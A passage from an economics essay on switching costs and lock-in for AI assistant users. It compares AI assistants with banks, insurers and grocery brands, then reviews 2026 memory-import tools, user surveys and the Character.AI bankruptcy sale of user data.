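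Businesses face a similar problem when they reach their customers through someone else's assistant. If customers use a firm's auditing AI from inside a general assistant, for example, the assistant's provider controls which specialist tools they see. *Going Headless?* describes three dangers for the specialist. The provider can build its own version of the tool or send customers to a competitor. It can also learn from the traffic which functions people want and where those functions fail, even if its terms forbid training on their data.

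Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol do not remove these dangers. They make it easy to connect the auditing tool to several assistants, but each provider still decides how often its assistant recommends the tool. According to the paper, the tool's economic position may therefore not carry over from one assistant to another, even though its interface does.

OpenAI has changed the terms for outside businesses more than once. In 2023 it offered a plugin from the software company Wolfram, and it later ended plugins. In 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which took a small fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT. By May 2026 its guidance steered most developers to checkout on their own sites and limited the in-app version to selected partners or tests. Firms that had built for the earlier arrangements had to adapt. These changes are clearer evidence of the platform's control than of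 hold-up, because a company that drops an unsuccessful product isn't necessarily demanding a larger share of anyone's profits.

*Going Headless?* advises specialists to divide their work according to who is accountable for it. Data extracted from invoices is easy to check, so a firm can safely offer extraction through any assistant. An audit conclusion needs evidence, review and a signature, and the firm should keep control of those. This follows from the property-rights argument, because a general provider can spread the cost of better planning software over every industry, but only the specialist has much reason to invest in audit records. The specialist should also work with several assistants, keep direct contact with its customers, and avoid adapting its product too closely to one platform. Where it can negotiate, it should ask for notice of technical changes, limits on the use of its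 data, and help with moving when the contract ends.

The paper has no data on whether firms that follow this advice do better. The advice also moves some of the dependence to the specialist's customers, since audit records that are hard for the platform to copy may be just as hard for a customer to take to another auditing firm.

Business customers can tie themselves to a provider without noticing. An employee tells an agent how to classify a transaction or when to approve an exception, and the instruction becomes company policy without anyone recording it as such. *Going Headless?* calls the future cost of maintaining and accounting for such instructions "rule debt". Unrecorded rules also raise the cost of switching, since a company has to find them before it can give them to a new provider. A company avoids much of this if it keeps its rules in its own documents, with a named person responsible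 for each rule.

Some firms have bought specialist AI companies. In March 2026 Bosch announced plans to buy Uptake, which predicts breakdowns in commercial vehicles, and in May Coupa acquired Rossum, which reads and classifies business documents. The deals alone can't show whether such buyers fear depending on an outside supplier or want the engineers and their methods. Atalay and colleagues' results would suggest the second motive.

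## How locked-in customers are treated: consumer markets, banks and insurers

Few households can buy the companies that supply them or negotiate long contracts with them. Most rely on being able to leave, so consumer markets are better evidence of how sellers treat people in Ruth's position.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

In the basic model of Farrell and Klemperer, two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods and can't commit to future prices. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching sellers costs the customer s. In the second period the rival won't charge less than c₂, so the current seller can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. Both sellers anticipate this extra profit and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first price down to c₁ − s.

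Suppose serving Ruth costs a provider $60 a year and leaving costs her $50, as before. She pays $10 for the first year and $110 for the second, a total of $120, which is what she would have paid if switching were free. She gets the low first price even if she doesn't foresee the second, because the sellers foresee it and lower the first price accordingly.

Banks follow this pattern when they give presents to people who open an account. But Farrell and Klemperer think the bargain and the overcharge seldom cancel out exactly. People buy too much at $10 and too little at $110. Sellers may also compete for new customers through marketing, which costs money without making anyone's subscription cheaper. There is also a limit to how low an opening price can go. If Ruth's service cost $30 a year to provide, the provider would have to pay her $20 to join, and that offer would attract many people who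 took the money and never came back. The provider keeps any part of the later overcharge that it can't give away in advance.

A seller that has to charge everyone the same price must choose between a high price that earns more from captive customers and a low one that wins new customers. The more captive customers it has, the more it loses by cutting its price, so a large seller tends to charge more and let smaller rivals grow. A new firm can therefore start fairly easily by serving customers who are new to the market, but it will struggle to become large by taking other firms' customers.

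The effect on average prices also depends on what buyers expect. If they suspect that a seller will raise its price once it has captured enough of them, fewer will respond to a price cut than if they expect it to last, so sellers have less reason to cut. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs can move average prices either way but are more likely to raise them, partly because sellers concentrate on their own customers and don't compete hard for each other's.

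### Estimates of switching costs

Economists can rarely observe switching costs directly, so they infer them from the better offers that people turn down. Farrell and Klemperer collected several estimates:

| Market | Estimated cost of switching |
|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | $3.43, more than the price of any brand |
| Norwegian bank loans | 4.12% of the loan |
| Finnish bank accounts | 0 to 11% of the average balance |
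| Israeli mobile phone services | About the price of an average phone |

These studies assume that customers consider only their current purchase. The cereal figure is also hard to take literally, since switching cereals requires no learning. A household that likes one brand best will keep buying it, so its purchases look much like those of a household that is stuck. Ruth's loyalty could also reflect either preference or being stuck.

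*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) separates taste from lock-in by looking at temporary sales. It uses shopping records from a large Midwestern city from 1993 to 1995, for 354 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought margarine. Sometimes a household left its favourite brand for one on sale and kept buying the second brand after the price went back up. Taste alone can't easily explain that, because the household had preferred the first brand at normal prices. The statistical model allowed each household its own tastes, so that steady preferences would not be mistaken for switching costs. The estimated switching costs were between 15% and 60% of the purchase price.

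### When switching costs lower prices

Dubé and colleagues then calculated what prices the brands would charge with and without these switching costs. Prices were lower with them, by up to 18% in the published version of the paper. The figure comes from a simulation, since no one can observe the same supermarket without its shoppers' habits. Prices were still lower when they made the switching costs several times larger.

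Luís Cabral, in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009), explains why small switching costs can lower average prices. Suppose two equally good brands compete for one shopper. The brand she bought last time can charge slightly more, and the other has to charge slightly less. These changes are about the same size, and each brand is about as likely as the other to make the next sale, so the average price hardly moves. But switching costs also give both brands a new reason to cut prices, because a sale today makes a sale next time more likely. On average, she therefore pays less.

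The argument holds only if switching costs are small and sellers care about future sales. When switching costs are large, customers nearly always stay with the brand they already buy and pay its higher price. In the simplest simulation by Dubé and colleagues, average prices fell at first as switching costs rose, then climbed above their starting level. When the simulated firms considered only the current sale, prices rose with switching costs from the start.

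Ruth's switching cost is probably in the range that raises prices. Leaving would cost her $50, or two and a half months of a $20 subscription, whereas the grocery shoppers lost less than the price of one carton. The sellers also aren't evenly matched, because her old assistant has her data and the rival doesn't. Switching costs for business telephone lines seem to have been in a similar range. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that American phone companies cut their toll-free prices once customers could keep their numbers when they switched, and that the cuts were larger on larger contracts.

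### Inertia in health insurance

In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Ben Handel describes a study of about 8,000 employees of a large American firm. Partway through the six years studied, the firm replaced most of its health plans and made everyone choose again. That year's choices showed what people wanted without a default plan. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even though prices had changed considerably.

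The effect is clearest in two groups of about 1,500 new employees with almost identical backgrounds. One group joined in the year of the change and the other a year later, when comprehensive cover had become $2,000 more expensive relative to the other plans. The later group had to choose at the new prices, and far fewer took comprehensive cover than in the earlier group, where many still had it because it was their default. Using a model that also included people's health risks and dislike of risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee $2,032 a year.

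Premiums in these plans followed each plan's costs in the previous year, so employees could lose this money without anyone trying to exploit them. Likewise, not everything Ruth loses by staying is hold-up. If a rival improves and her provider doesn't, she loses by not switching, even though her own terms haven't changed.

Handel then simulated what would happen if better information cut the effect of inertia by 75%. The average employee was worse off by 8% of the average premium, or more than $100 a year per family. Healthy people who stay in comprehensive plans out of habit help pay for sick people in the same plans. When the healthy people start shopping around, they leave, the average cost of those who remain goes up, and the higher premium drives out more people. In the simulation, hardly anyone ended up with comprehensive cover. Handel doesn't recommend withholding information, partly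 because active customers make insurers compete harder. Regulators could instead move money between insurers according to how sick their customers are, or subsidise comprehensive cover more.

A flat-rate AI subscription is somewhat like health insurance, because heavy users cost more to serve than light ones but everyone pays the same fee. If switching became effortless, light users might leave for cheaper plans, and the provider would have to raise the price for the rest. Portability could therefore raise the price for a heavy user like Ruth. But an AI provider can limit messages or charge for extra use, while health insurers often can't charge the sick more, so the subscription is much less likely to collapse.

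### How a bank gains power over a borrower it knows well

Business lending is a closer parallel to Ruth's case, because the bank's advantage is mainly information. A bank that has lent to a firm for years has seen how the firm handles a bad month and whether its forecasts come true, while other banks haven't. Steven Sharpe (1990), in *Asymmetric Information, Bank Lending, and Implicit Contracts*, modelled how the bank can use that knowledge.

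Suppose half of all firms are good and always repay, and half are bad and repay 80% of the time. Each firm borrows $100 this year and another $100 next year, whatever happened to the first loan. The bank that makes the first loan learns whether the firm is good or bad. For simplicity, the bank pays nothing for the money it lends.

A bank could break even by asking for $100 back from a firm it knew was good. It would need $125 from a firm it knew was bad, because that firm would repay only four times in five. It would need about $111 from a firm it knew nothing about.

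When the second loan comes up, an outside bank might offer to lend any firm $100 if it repays $111. The inside bank would then ask its good borrowers for $110 and let the bad ones leave. The outside bank would end up lending only to bad firms and getting back an average of $89 for every $100 lent. This is the winner's curse, meaning that an uninformed bidder tends to win only when a better-informed one didn't want the prize. Outside banks that expect this ask for more than $111, so a good firm has to pay its own bank well over $100 even though lending to it carries no risk.

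Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden showed in 2004 that the outside banks would have to vary their offers unpredictably, since the inside bank could undercut any fixed offer. In this example, the inside bank makes an average profit of about $11 on each good firm's second loan. Half of new firms are good, so each new firm is worth an average of $5.56 in later profit. Banks competing for new firms give up that profit on the first loan by asking for about $105 instead of $111. Farrell and Klemperer describe the same sequence of bargain and overcharge, but here leaving is expensive because of the bank's private knowledge.

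In Sharpe's model, lock-in wastes capital as well as transferring money. Banks charge untested firms too little and proven firms too much, so too much capital goes to untested firms. Sharpe argued that banks could avoid this if they had a reputation for treating good borrowers fairly and wanted to keep it. This argument is a version of the common-stake view.

Raghuram Rajan (1992), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, argued that a bank's knowledge of a project can discourage its owner from working harder. A bank that watches a project closely can refuse to renew the loan if things go badly, which keeps more money from going into a failing project. But it can also threaten not to renew when things go well, to get a share of the profit. Suppose extra work would cost the owner $30 and raise the project's profit by $50. If the bank will take half of the gain, the owner would get only $25, so the extra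 work isn't worth doing.

An arm's-length lender, such as a bondholder, learns too little about the firm to make such demands. The owner would keep the whole $50 and do the work, but the bondholder couldn't stop a failing project. Rajan proposes that firms borrow from both kinds of lender, so that the bank has enough at stake to watch the firm but can't take most of the profit. Ruth could similarly use one assistant for the work that needs her full history and another for the rest.

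### What long relationships do for borrowers

The same knowledge that gives the bank its power also helps the borrower. A young firm with few financial records may get no loan from a bank that doesn't know it. Mitchell Petersen and Rajan found in 1994 that small American firms with close ties to a lender could borrow more, although the ties had a smaller effect on the interest rate. Allen Berger and Gregory Udell found in 1995 that firms with longer relationships paid lower rates and had to put up collateral less often.

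Other results fit the hold-up story better. Di Filippo, Giordana and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Bank Lending in the Euro Area*. They describe a second study by Petersen and Rajan, in which American banks lent cheaply to young firms and expected to earn the money back once those firms depended on them. They attribute the mixed results to differences in data, methods, borrower size and the strength of competition. Part of the reason must be that firms with long relationships have also survived, so any lender would offer them better terms.

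### Loan rates before and after a switch

Studies of firms that change banks agree with one another more. In *Time for a change*, Ioannidou and Ongena (2010) compared the new loans of Bolivian firms that switched banks with similar new loans from the banks those firms already used. In the paper's 2007 working version, the new bank's rate was more than 0.8 percentage points lower. Over the next year and a half, the new bank cut the rate by another 0.35 points. It then raised the rate, slowly at first and later sharply, until the firm was paying about as much as before it switched, according to a summary by Di Filippo and colleagues.

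Di Filippo and colleagues looked for the same cycle in 7.3 million business loans that banks in 19 euro-area countries made between January 2021 and June 2025. They counted a loan as a switch if the firm hadn't borrowed from that bank in the previous 12 months. On a simple average, switchers paid 10 basis points more than other borrowers, but they were also younger and smaller and took out longer loans. Compared with firms of similar size, age, region and risk that borrowed from the same bank in the same month, switchers paid about 10 basis points less and could borrow about €13,000 more, for about three months longer. These advantages shrank on later loans from the new bank.

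A discount of 10 basis points saves about €200 a year on a loan of €200,000, which is roughly the average size. That is far less than in Bolivia, but the two studies measure different things. The Bolivian figure compares the new bank with the firm's old banks, so it shows what the firm gains by leaving. The euro-area figure compares new and existing customers of one bank, so it shows how much less a bank charges customers it is trying to attract. In regions where a few banks dominated, the discount was larger but fewer firms switched, so a good offer to new customers isn't evidence that customers in general can switch easily.

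Customers who switch also seem to get better terms when they could have stayed. Bonfim, Nogueira and Ongena (2020), in *Sorry, We're Closed*, found that Portuguese firms that chose to switch banks got 63 basis points off their loan rates. Firms that had to find another bank in a hurry because their own bank's local branches had closed got no discount, even though they defaulted less often than the firms that switched by choice. A firm whose branch has closed has less to bargain with, because it can't as easily turn down a poor offer and stay with its old bank. By the same logic, Ruth would do better to look for a new assistant before the provider withdraws her old one.

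*Time for a Change of Scenery* examines all the business loans that a large Chinese bank made from 2010 to 2020, and finds the same cycle when firms moved between its branches. The new branch gave a discount, lowered the rate further and later raised it. Financial technology inside the bank at first weakened the hold-up and then strengthened it. Evidently, what one branch knows about a customer doesn't necessarily help that customer at another, even when the same company owns both.

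### When rivals can see the record

If hold-up comes from what rivals don't know, giving them the information should reduce it. In the worked example, a good firm would then pay $100 for its second loan, but new borrowers would pay $111 for their first loan instead of $105, because banks would no longer have a reason to subsidise it. The higher price of first loans would offset what good borrowers save later.

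Something like this happened when Bosnia and Herzegovina set up a credit registry that made lenders share information about small-business loans. Bos, De Haas and Millone (2016) found that lenders rejected more applications and gave first-time borrowers smaller, shorter and more expensive loans. Repeat borrowers gained, and fewer borrowers defaulted. A later paper by De Haas, Millone and Bos found that the repeat borrowers who got larger loans at lower rates were those whose relationship with the lender began after the registry opened.

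A firm can also give a particular rival bank information directly. Using data on every firm-bank pair in Norway, Cao, Garcia-Appendini and Huylebroek (2024), in *Banking on Deposit Relationships*, show that an outside bank is at less of a disadvantage when the firm already has a deposit account there. The account lets the bank see money coming in and going out before it has made the firm a loan. Similarly, a second assistant could be at less of a disadvantage if Ruth already uses it.

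### Car insurers that monitor driving

Unlike banks, which learn about borrowers by lending to them, some insurers have to pay for their information, and that changes the case for sharing it. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studies a large American car insurer whose customers could earn a discount on later premiums by letting it track their driving for a short period. The insurer kept the results to itself, so a safe driver who left had no comparable record to show a competitor.

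Safer drivers were more likely to agree to the monitoring, and those who agreed drove 30% more safely while it lasted. Jin and Vasserman modelled the market using the insurer's records and its competitors' prices, and estimated that the programme greatly increased both profit and total welfare. But many drivers were reluctant to take part, so the insurer in effect had to buy their data with large discounts. It recovered the cost by keeping safe drivers whom its rivals could not identify.

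They then simulated a rule that made the insurer publish what it had learned from monitoring drivers. Rivals could compete for the safe drivers without paying for any monitoring, so the insurer had less reason to offer discounts to drivers who agreed to be monitored. Fewer people signed up, and consumers as a group ended up worse off.

This is the best quantitative support for the argument that portability can discourage a firm from collecting useful data. But it is a simulation of one insurer's programme, and the result depends on data the insurer had to pay for. It is therefore much more relevant to conclusions that a provider pays to draw than to what Ruth herself tells the assistant.

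### A separate price for each customer

All these sellers would earn more if they knew what each customer would pay to stay. Suppose a provider has ten subscribers. Ruth would lose $50 by leaving, and the other nine would each lose $5. Spread over a year, Ruth would accept a price increase of up to $4.17 a month, and the others up to 42 cents. If the provider must charge everyone the same, it can raise the price by 42 cents and keep all ten, or by $4.17 and keep only Ruth. Either increase brings in an extra $4.17 a month, but the larger one also loses nine subscriptions, so the provider chooses 42 cents. If it can charge each subscriber a different price, it collects an extra $7.92 a month, more than half of it from Ruth.

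A user's data could help the provider estimate how much it can charge her before she leaves. The data shows how often she depends on the assistant and for what, and she may have asked it whether a rival's plan was worth switching to. The provider could use this information without publishing a different price for every user. It could offer discounts only to people who seemed about to cancel, or tighten usage limits for those who seemed unlikely to.

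But personalized pricing doesn't always hurt customers. Economists often study it with a model of a street that has a seller at each end. A customer's distance from a seller represents how badly that seller's product suits them, and a customer next door to one seller finds the other's product $10 worse. If selling costs nothing and each seller has to charge everyone the same price, both charge $10. If both sellers know where each customer lives and can set individual prices, they compete for each customer separately. The customer next door still pays $10, but one halfway along the street pays nothing, and the average price is $5.

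If only one seller knows the addresses, the other's best single price is $5. The informed seller charges the customer next door $15, serves three-quarters of the street and gets an average of $7.50 per customer. Most people pay less than the single price of $10, but the quarter who live nearest to the informed seller pay more.

Ikuta (2026), in *Personalization, Disclosure, and Investment Distortions*, starts from this model and lets customers disclose information so that the seller's AI can fit the product to them. When both firms personalize, each charges a customer exactly the amount by which its offer beats the other's:

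price = max(0, cost of the rival's poorer fit − cost of this firm's own imperfect fit)

where the second cost includes the customer's discomfort at disclosing the information. Every dollar by which the firm improves the fit therefore goes into its price. In this case the firms invest the right amount in their AI, because each collects what its investment adds.

When only one firm personalizes, that no longer holds. Its investment makes its rival cut prices, which reduces what it can charge. In Ikuta's main simulation, the firm therefore invests nothing, although some investment would benefit society. With other parameter values, it could also invest too much. Some customers buy from the personalizing firm because it can offer them a special price, even though the rival's product would suit them better.

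Ruth's market resembles the one-sided case, since her old provider knows her and the rival doesn't. A year of data moves her closer to her provider's end of the street, and customers nearest the informed seller pay more. But Ikuta's model has no switching costs, and its customers disclose information only after seeing the price. Ruth disclosed hers first, so she is also exposed to hold-up.

### How AI assistants compare

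The table compares what these sellers know, whether a customer can pass that knowledge to a rival, and how long the rival would otherwise take to learn it.

| Seller | What it knows | Whether the customer can pass it on | How long a rival takes to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket brand | Almost nothing about the individual shopper | Nothing needs passing on | No learning needed |
| Bank | How the firm repays and how well it is run | Partly, through a credit registry or an account at a second bank | Much of it within a year |
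| Car insurer with monitoring | How safely the person drives | Only if the insurer releases the results | One period of monitoring |
| AI assistant | The user's preferences, past work and private life | Transcripts yes, most of the provider's conclusions no | Days for preferences, up to a year for facts without the transcripts |

A rival bank's main problem is that it can't trust what borrowers tell it. Every firm says it is a good risk, and the bad risks have the most reason to say so. Ruth has no reason to lie about how she likes her quarterly summaries, so a rival assistant can act on what she tells it. The rival also has little to fear from the winner's curse, because most users who leave another assistant are worth having as customers, unlike some borrowers whose own bank has turned them down. The main exception is the very heavy user on a flat-rate plan, whom the old provider may be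 glad to lose. For nearly everyone else, a copy of their transcripts would help them switch providers more than a similar set of records would help a firm switch banks.

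## What has happened so far in the market for AI assistants

Transcripts should make an assistant easier to leave than a bank, but we can't infer from this how many people leave or how providers treat those who stay. There is less evidence about assistants than about banks or groceries, because the market is young and providers don't share their usage records.

### How many assistants people use

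Jennifer Zou surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how AI assistants mention its clients' brands. She recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and kept those who had used an assistant in the past month. She weighted their answers so that the sample matched American AI users in age and education.

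| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |

Four in five users had tried an assistant other than their main one (the one they use for most of their tasks), but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. The users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, who were probably more technical, used an average of 2.83 platforms each.

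About two-thirds of ChatGPT users make it their main assistant, compared with one-third of Gemini users. Lock-in could explain the gap, since ChatGPT came first and has had longer to collect its users' histories. But ChatGPT's users may prefer it for other reasons, and Gemini may have many occasional users who come across it in Google's other products.

Zou also asked people why they had chosen their main assistant. Claude's users rated how well it suited them highest, at 4.0 out of 5, and habit lowest, though still at 3.3. People are not very good at telling habit from preference in their own behaviour, and Zou says the survey leaves open how much task fit and habit each contribute.

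Claude is the main assistant for 33% of people who use AI for coding, although its overall share is 7%. So people do move a task to another assistant when they think it does the job better. Coding is probably one of the easiest tasks to move, because the new assistant can read the code and needs to know little about the person. Ruth's client work depends far more on her history.

A researcher could separate lock-in from satisfaction by copying Handel's comparison of new employees with those who had joined a year earlier. Suppose one group of people chose their first assistant in 2024 and a similar group chose theirs in 2026. If the second group picked Gemini much more often, many of the first group are probably staying with ChatGPT out of inertia. Zou's survey can't show this because it compares everyone at a single moment.

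Inertia can keep a user with an assistant even when switching would take little effort. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, keeps using Gemini for his hobbies because it has learned that he is "crazy about birds". He thinks he could give Claude the same context in a day, but finds the prospect "just too annoying". He also uses other models, so lock-in can affect one part of a person's AI use without affecting the rest.

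### How many people have switched

Only 14 people in *Beyond Benchmarks* had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 of them from ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT users are more likely to leave, because ChatGPT has most of the users. Given Zou's market share figures, we would expect about nine of the 14 to come from ChatGPT even if users of every assistant were equally likely to leave. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more models were less satisfied with Claude. Some of them may have been looking for a replacement, so using several assistants can be a step towards switching.

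The largest movement of users described in news reports had little to do with prices or quality. Downloads of Claude surged after President Trump barred it from government use, according to QOSHE's *Switching to Anthropic?* (2026). Users were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time. *The #QuitGPT Movement Hit 4 Million. The Real Migration Hasn't Started Yet* (2026), a post on the personal blog rentierdigital.xyz, put the number of participants at 4 million by March 19 and ChatGPT's share of the American app market at 45%.

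These figures are second-hand, and people who joined the boycott did not necessarily close their accounts. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and three months later it was still the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents. The episode still matters for the common-stake view, because that view relies partly on users getting angry enough to leave even at a loss to themselves, and some evidently do, at least over politics.

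Businesses that build on a provider's models have more to rebuild than consumers do when they switch. The same blog contrasts a consumer, who can move saved preferences in a minute, with a developer whose program used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that OpenAI scheduled to close in August 2026. Those developers had to rewrite their programs whether they stayed or left. The closure cost them money, but it also made leaving cheaper relative to staying for a while, because they had to do much of the work of switching anyway. A provider that wanted to exploit its developers' dependence would not normally give them such a good opportunity to leave.

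*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, by Mozilla.ai, describes a less visible way that developers become tied to a provider. When a provider's model runs inside the provider's own software and keeps its hidden session state, some benchmark scores double or triple. A developer who wants the same results elsewhere has to redesign much of the surrounding program. Mozilla.ai makes open tools, so it has an interest in this argument. The article covers how hard it is to switch, but not how many businesses stayed for that reason.

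### The import tools of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic and then Google released tools for importing data from other assistants. Anthropic's was at first only for paying customers. It now works on every plan, including the free one, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. The user copies a prompt from Claude into the old assistant, which lists everything it remembers about them. The prompt includes instructions to keep the user's own words where possible, not to summarise, and to confirm whether the list is complete. The user pastes the list into Claude, which picks out the main points and stores them as separate entries.

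The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* points out that Google borrowed this method. Google also added a way to upload whole chat histories. Users can upload five files a day of up to 5 GB each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. They can search the imported conversations and continue them in Gemini.

| What the old assistant holds | Import to Claude | Import to Gemini |
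|---|---|---|
| Saved facts and preferences | As a pasted list | As a pasted list |
| Past conversations | Not part of the tool | Yes, as text |
| Images, files and attachments | No | No |
| The old provider's conclusions about the user | Only what the old assistant writes out | Only what the old assistant writes out |

Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History* reports that the import is limited to text. Ruth would lose the receipts she had photographed but keep what the assistant said about them. Anthropic calls its tool experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so details about her clients might transfer without those about her divorce, which some people would prefer.

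Google's tool is the more useful of the two for her, because Goyal and Ray's experiments suggested that transcripts are a safer basis for a new memory than a list written by the old model. But the tool doesn't accept work or school accounts, so a bookkeeper whose employer provides the assistant can't use it. It is also unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where people have a legal right to export their data, though that right is of limited help if the new provider has no way to import it.

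Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini this way gives a second company a copy of all the chats they import. If Ruth did this, Google would also get whatever her chats contain about her clients, who might object.

Providers build such tools to make it easier for rivals' customers to switch. Google's product manager writes in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". In the earlier example, transferring 60% of the benefit of Ruth's file cut her cost of leaving from $50 to $20. For a rival, that is as good as giving her $30, or a month and a half of a $20 monthly subscription, and it costs the rival almost nothing per customer. Unlike a price cut, this saving also goes only to people who have a history to bring.

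A market leader gains less from such a tool, since it has more customers to lose and fewer to win. OpenAI lets people download their chats but not transfer their memories, even between two ChatGPT accounts. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) notes that a proposal for portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum attracted little interest. The lack of memory transfer fits the theory, though a company may also be slow to build a feature for reasons unrelated to competition.

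Anthropic also makes it easy to leave. Users can ask Claude to write out its memories word for word and save the result. Anthropic risks little by allowing this because it has only 7% of the market. New users may also confide in Claude more readily if they know they can leave, just as the developers Xie describes build more on a platform that lets them leave. Meta lets users download account information from its AI app, website and smart glasses in HTML or in JSON, a format that other programs can read.

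All these arrangements depend on the provider that the user is leaving. The old assistant writes the pasted list, and its provider could change what the assistant will include. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* describes a manual export and upload. The direct transfers between companies that European law calls for remain rare, according to the Data Transfer Initiative. The import tools therefore reduce lock-in only as long as the larger providers tolerate them.

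### Whether providers have worsened their terms

If providers were exploiting locked-in users, we would expect terms to worsen after people had built up a history with a service, by more than costs could explain. The evidence would be stronger if terms worsened more for old customers than for new ones. ChatGPT's subscription price hasn't followed this pattern. OpenAI charged $20 a month for its first paid plan in 2023 and still offered a $20 plan in December 2026, with a far better product.

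However, that is weak evidence for the common-stake view, because both views predict generous terms at this stage. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, firms offer bargains first, and providers of AI assistants are still signing up new users. Zou found that only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's are on a paid plan.

Providers have at times tightened limits on use. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans and said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. For someone like LaurenClev, who ran out of capacity on Claude, a limit is as unwelcome as a price rise. But costs explain limits well, because heavy users on a flat fee are expensive to serve. The heaviest users also tend to have the largest files, so even a limit set purely to control costs would affect the most locked-in people. Better evidence of hold-up would be a provider relaxing its limits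 for newcomers or for people who had started to cancel.

Advertising and new uses of data are harder to judge. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring ways to advertise on their chatbots. Meta's privacy policy already lets it use conversations with Meta AI, except those on certain sensitive topics such as health and religion, to personalise advertising across its services. Google has decided to train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out.

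Zou's survey helps show which of these changes a locked-in user would put up with. Each person chose six times between two imaginary plans. The plans differed in price and in three practices: whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to calculate how much users would pay each month to avoid each practice.

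In the earlier example, Ruth would tolerate a loss of up to $4.17 a month before leaving, or $1.67 if 60% of the benefit of her file moved with her. If she felt as strongly as the average respondent, and a rival at the same price avoided the practice, she would respond as follows:

| New practice | Worth avoiding, per month | Ruth's response if nothing transfers | Ruth's response if 60% transfers |
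|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | Stays | Leaves |

Her data would therefore keep her with a provider that began training on her conversations, but not with one that began showing her adverts. For highly sensitive tasks, the average value people place on avoiding training rises to $4.35, which would be just enough to make her leave. These values come from answers about hypothetical plans, so their order is more reliable than the amounts.

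People can't leave over a practice they don't know about, and roughly 60% of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. A provider can therefore start training on conversations and lose few customers, even if none of them is locked in. Ignorance explains wider use of data at least as well as lock-in does. Google's default for uploads also applies to first-time users of the feature, who have no history there to lose.

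Sponsored answers are more visible, and on these figures a provider that introduced them alone would lose many users. If the three largest companies all introduce them, users will have fewer alternatives. That would be weak competition, which Klein and colleagues distinguish from hold-up because it harms new customers as much as existing ones. Providers also have a financial reason to carry advertising, since most users pay nothing but cost money to serve. Search engines adopted advertising for the same reason, and they did not need to remember users' work to do so.

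So far, there is no clear case of a large provider worsening its terms because users had come to depend on it. But if a provider did this quietly, outsiders would struggle to detect it.

### The sale of Character.AI

Users' data can also pass to a new owner whose intentions they had no chance to judge. On Character.AI, people talked to invented characters, often about very private matters, and sometimes became strongly attached to them. The platform's owner filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and intended to sell substantially all its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

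That month, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for bidders included none of them. In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million in cash, as its opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the bid on condition that the company reveal it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

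Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The files included chats with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The states said that the deal did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The company argued that the same policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

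Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The buyer gets the brand, the apps, the AI models and the users' information, but not the accounts of people under 18. The court still had to approve the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

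Character.AI insists that it isn't selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and people will keep their characters and chat histories. This does benefit users, who would have kept their privacy but lost what they had built up if the company had closed and destroyed everything. Because the data is specific to the service and not to the company that owns it, a buyer can preserve its value and then use the data as leverage, just as the old owner could.

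The price is about $1.70 per adult account, which also covers the brand and the models. It could be this low because the data is worth little outside the relationship, or because the company faces lawsuits and state investigations. Many of the accounts are also probably inactive.

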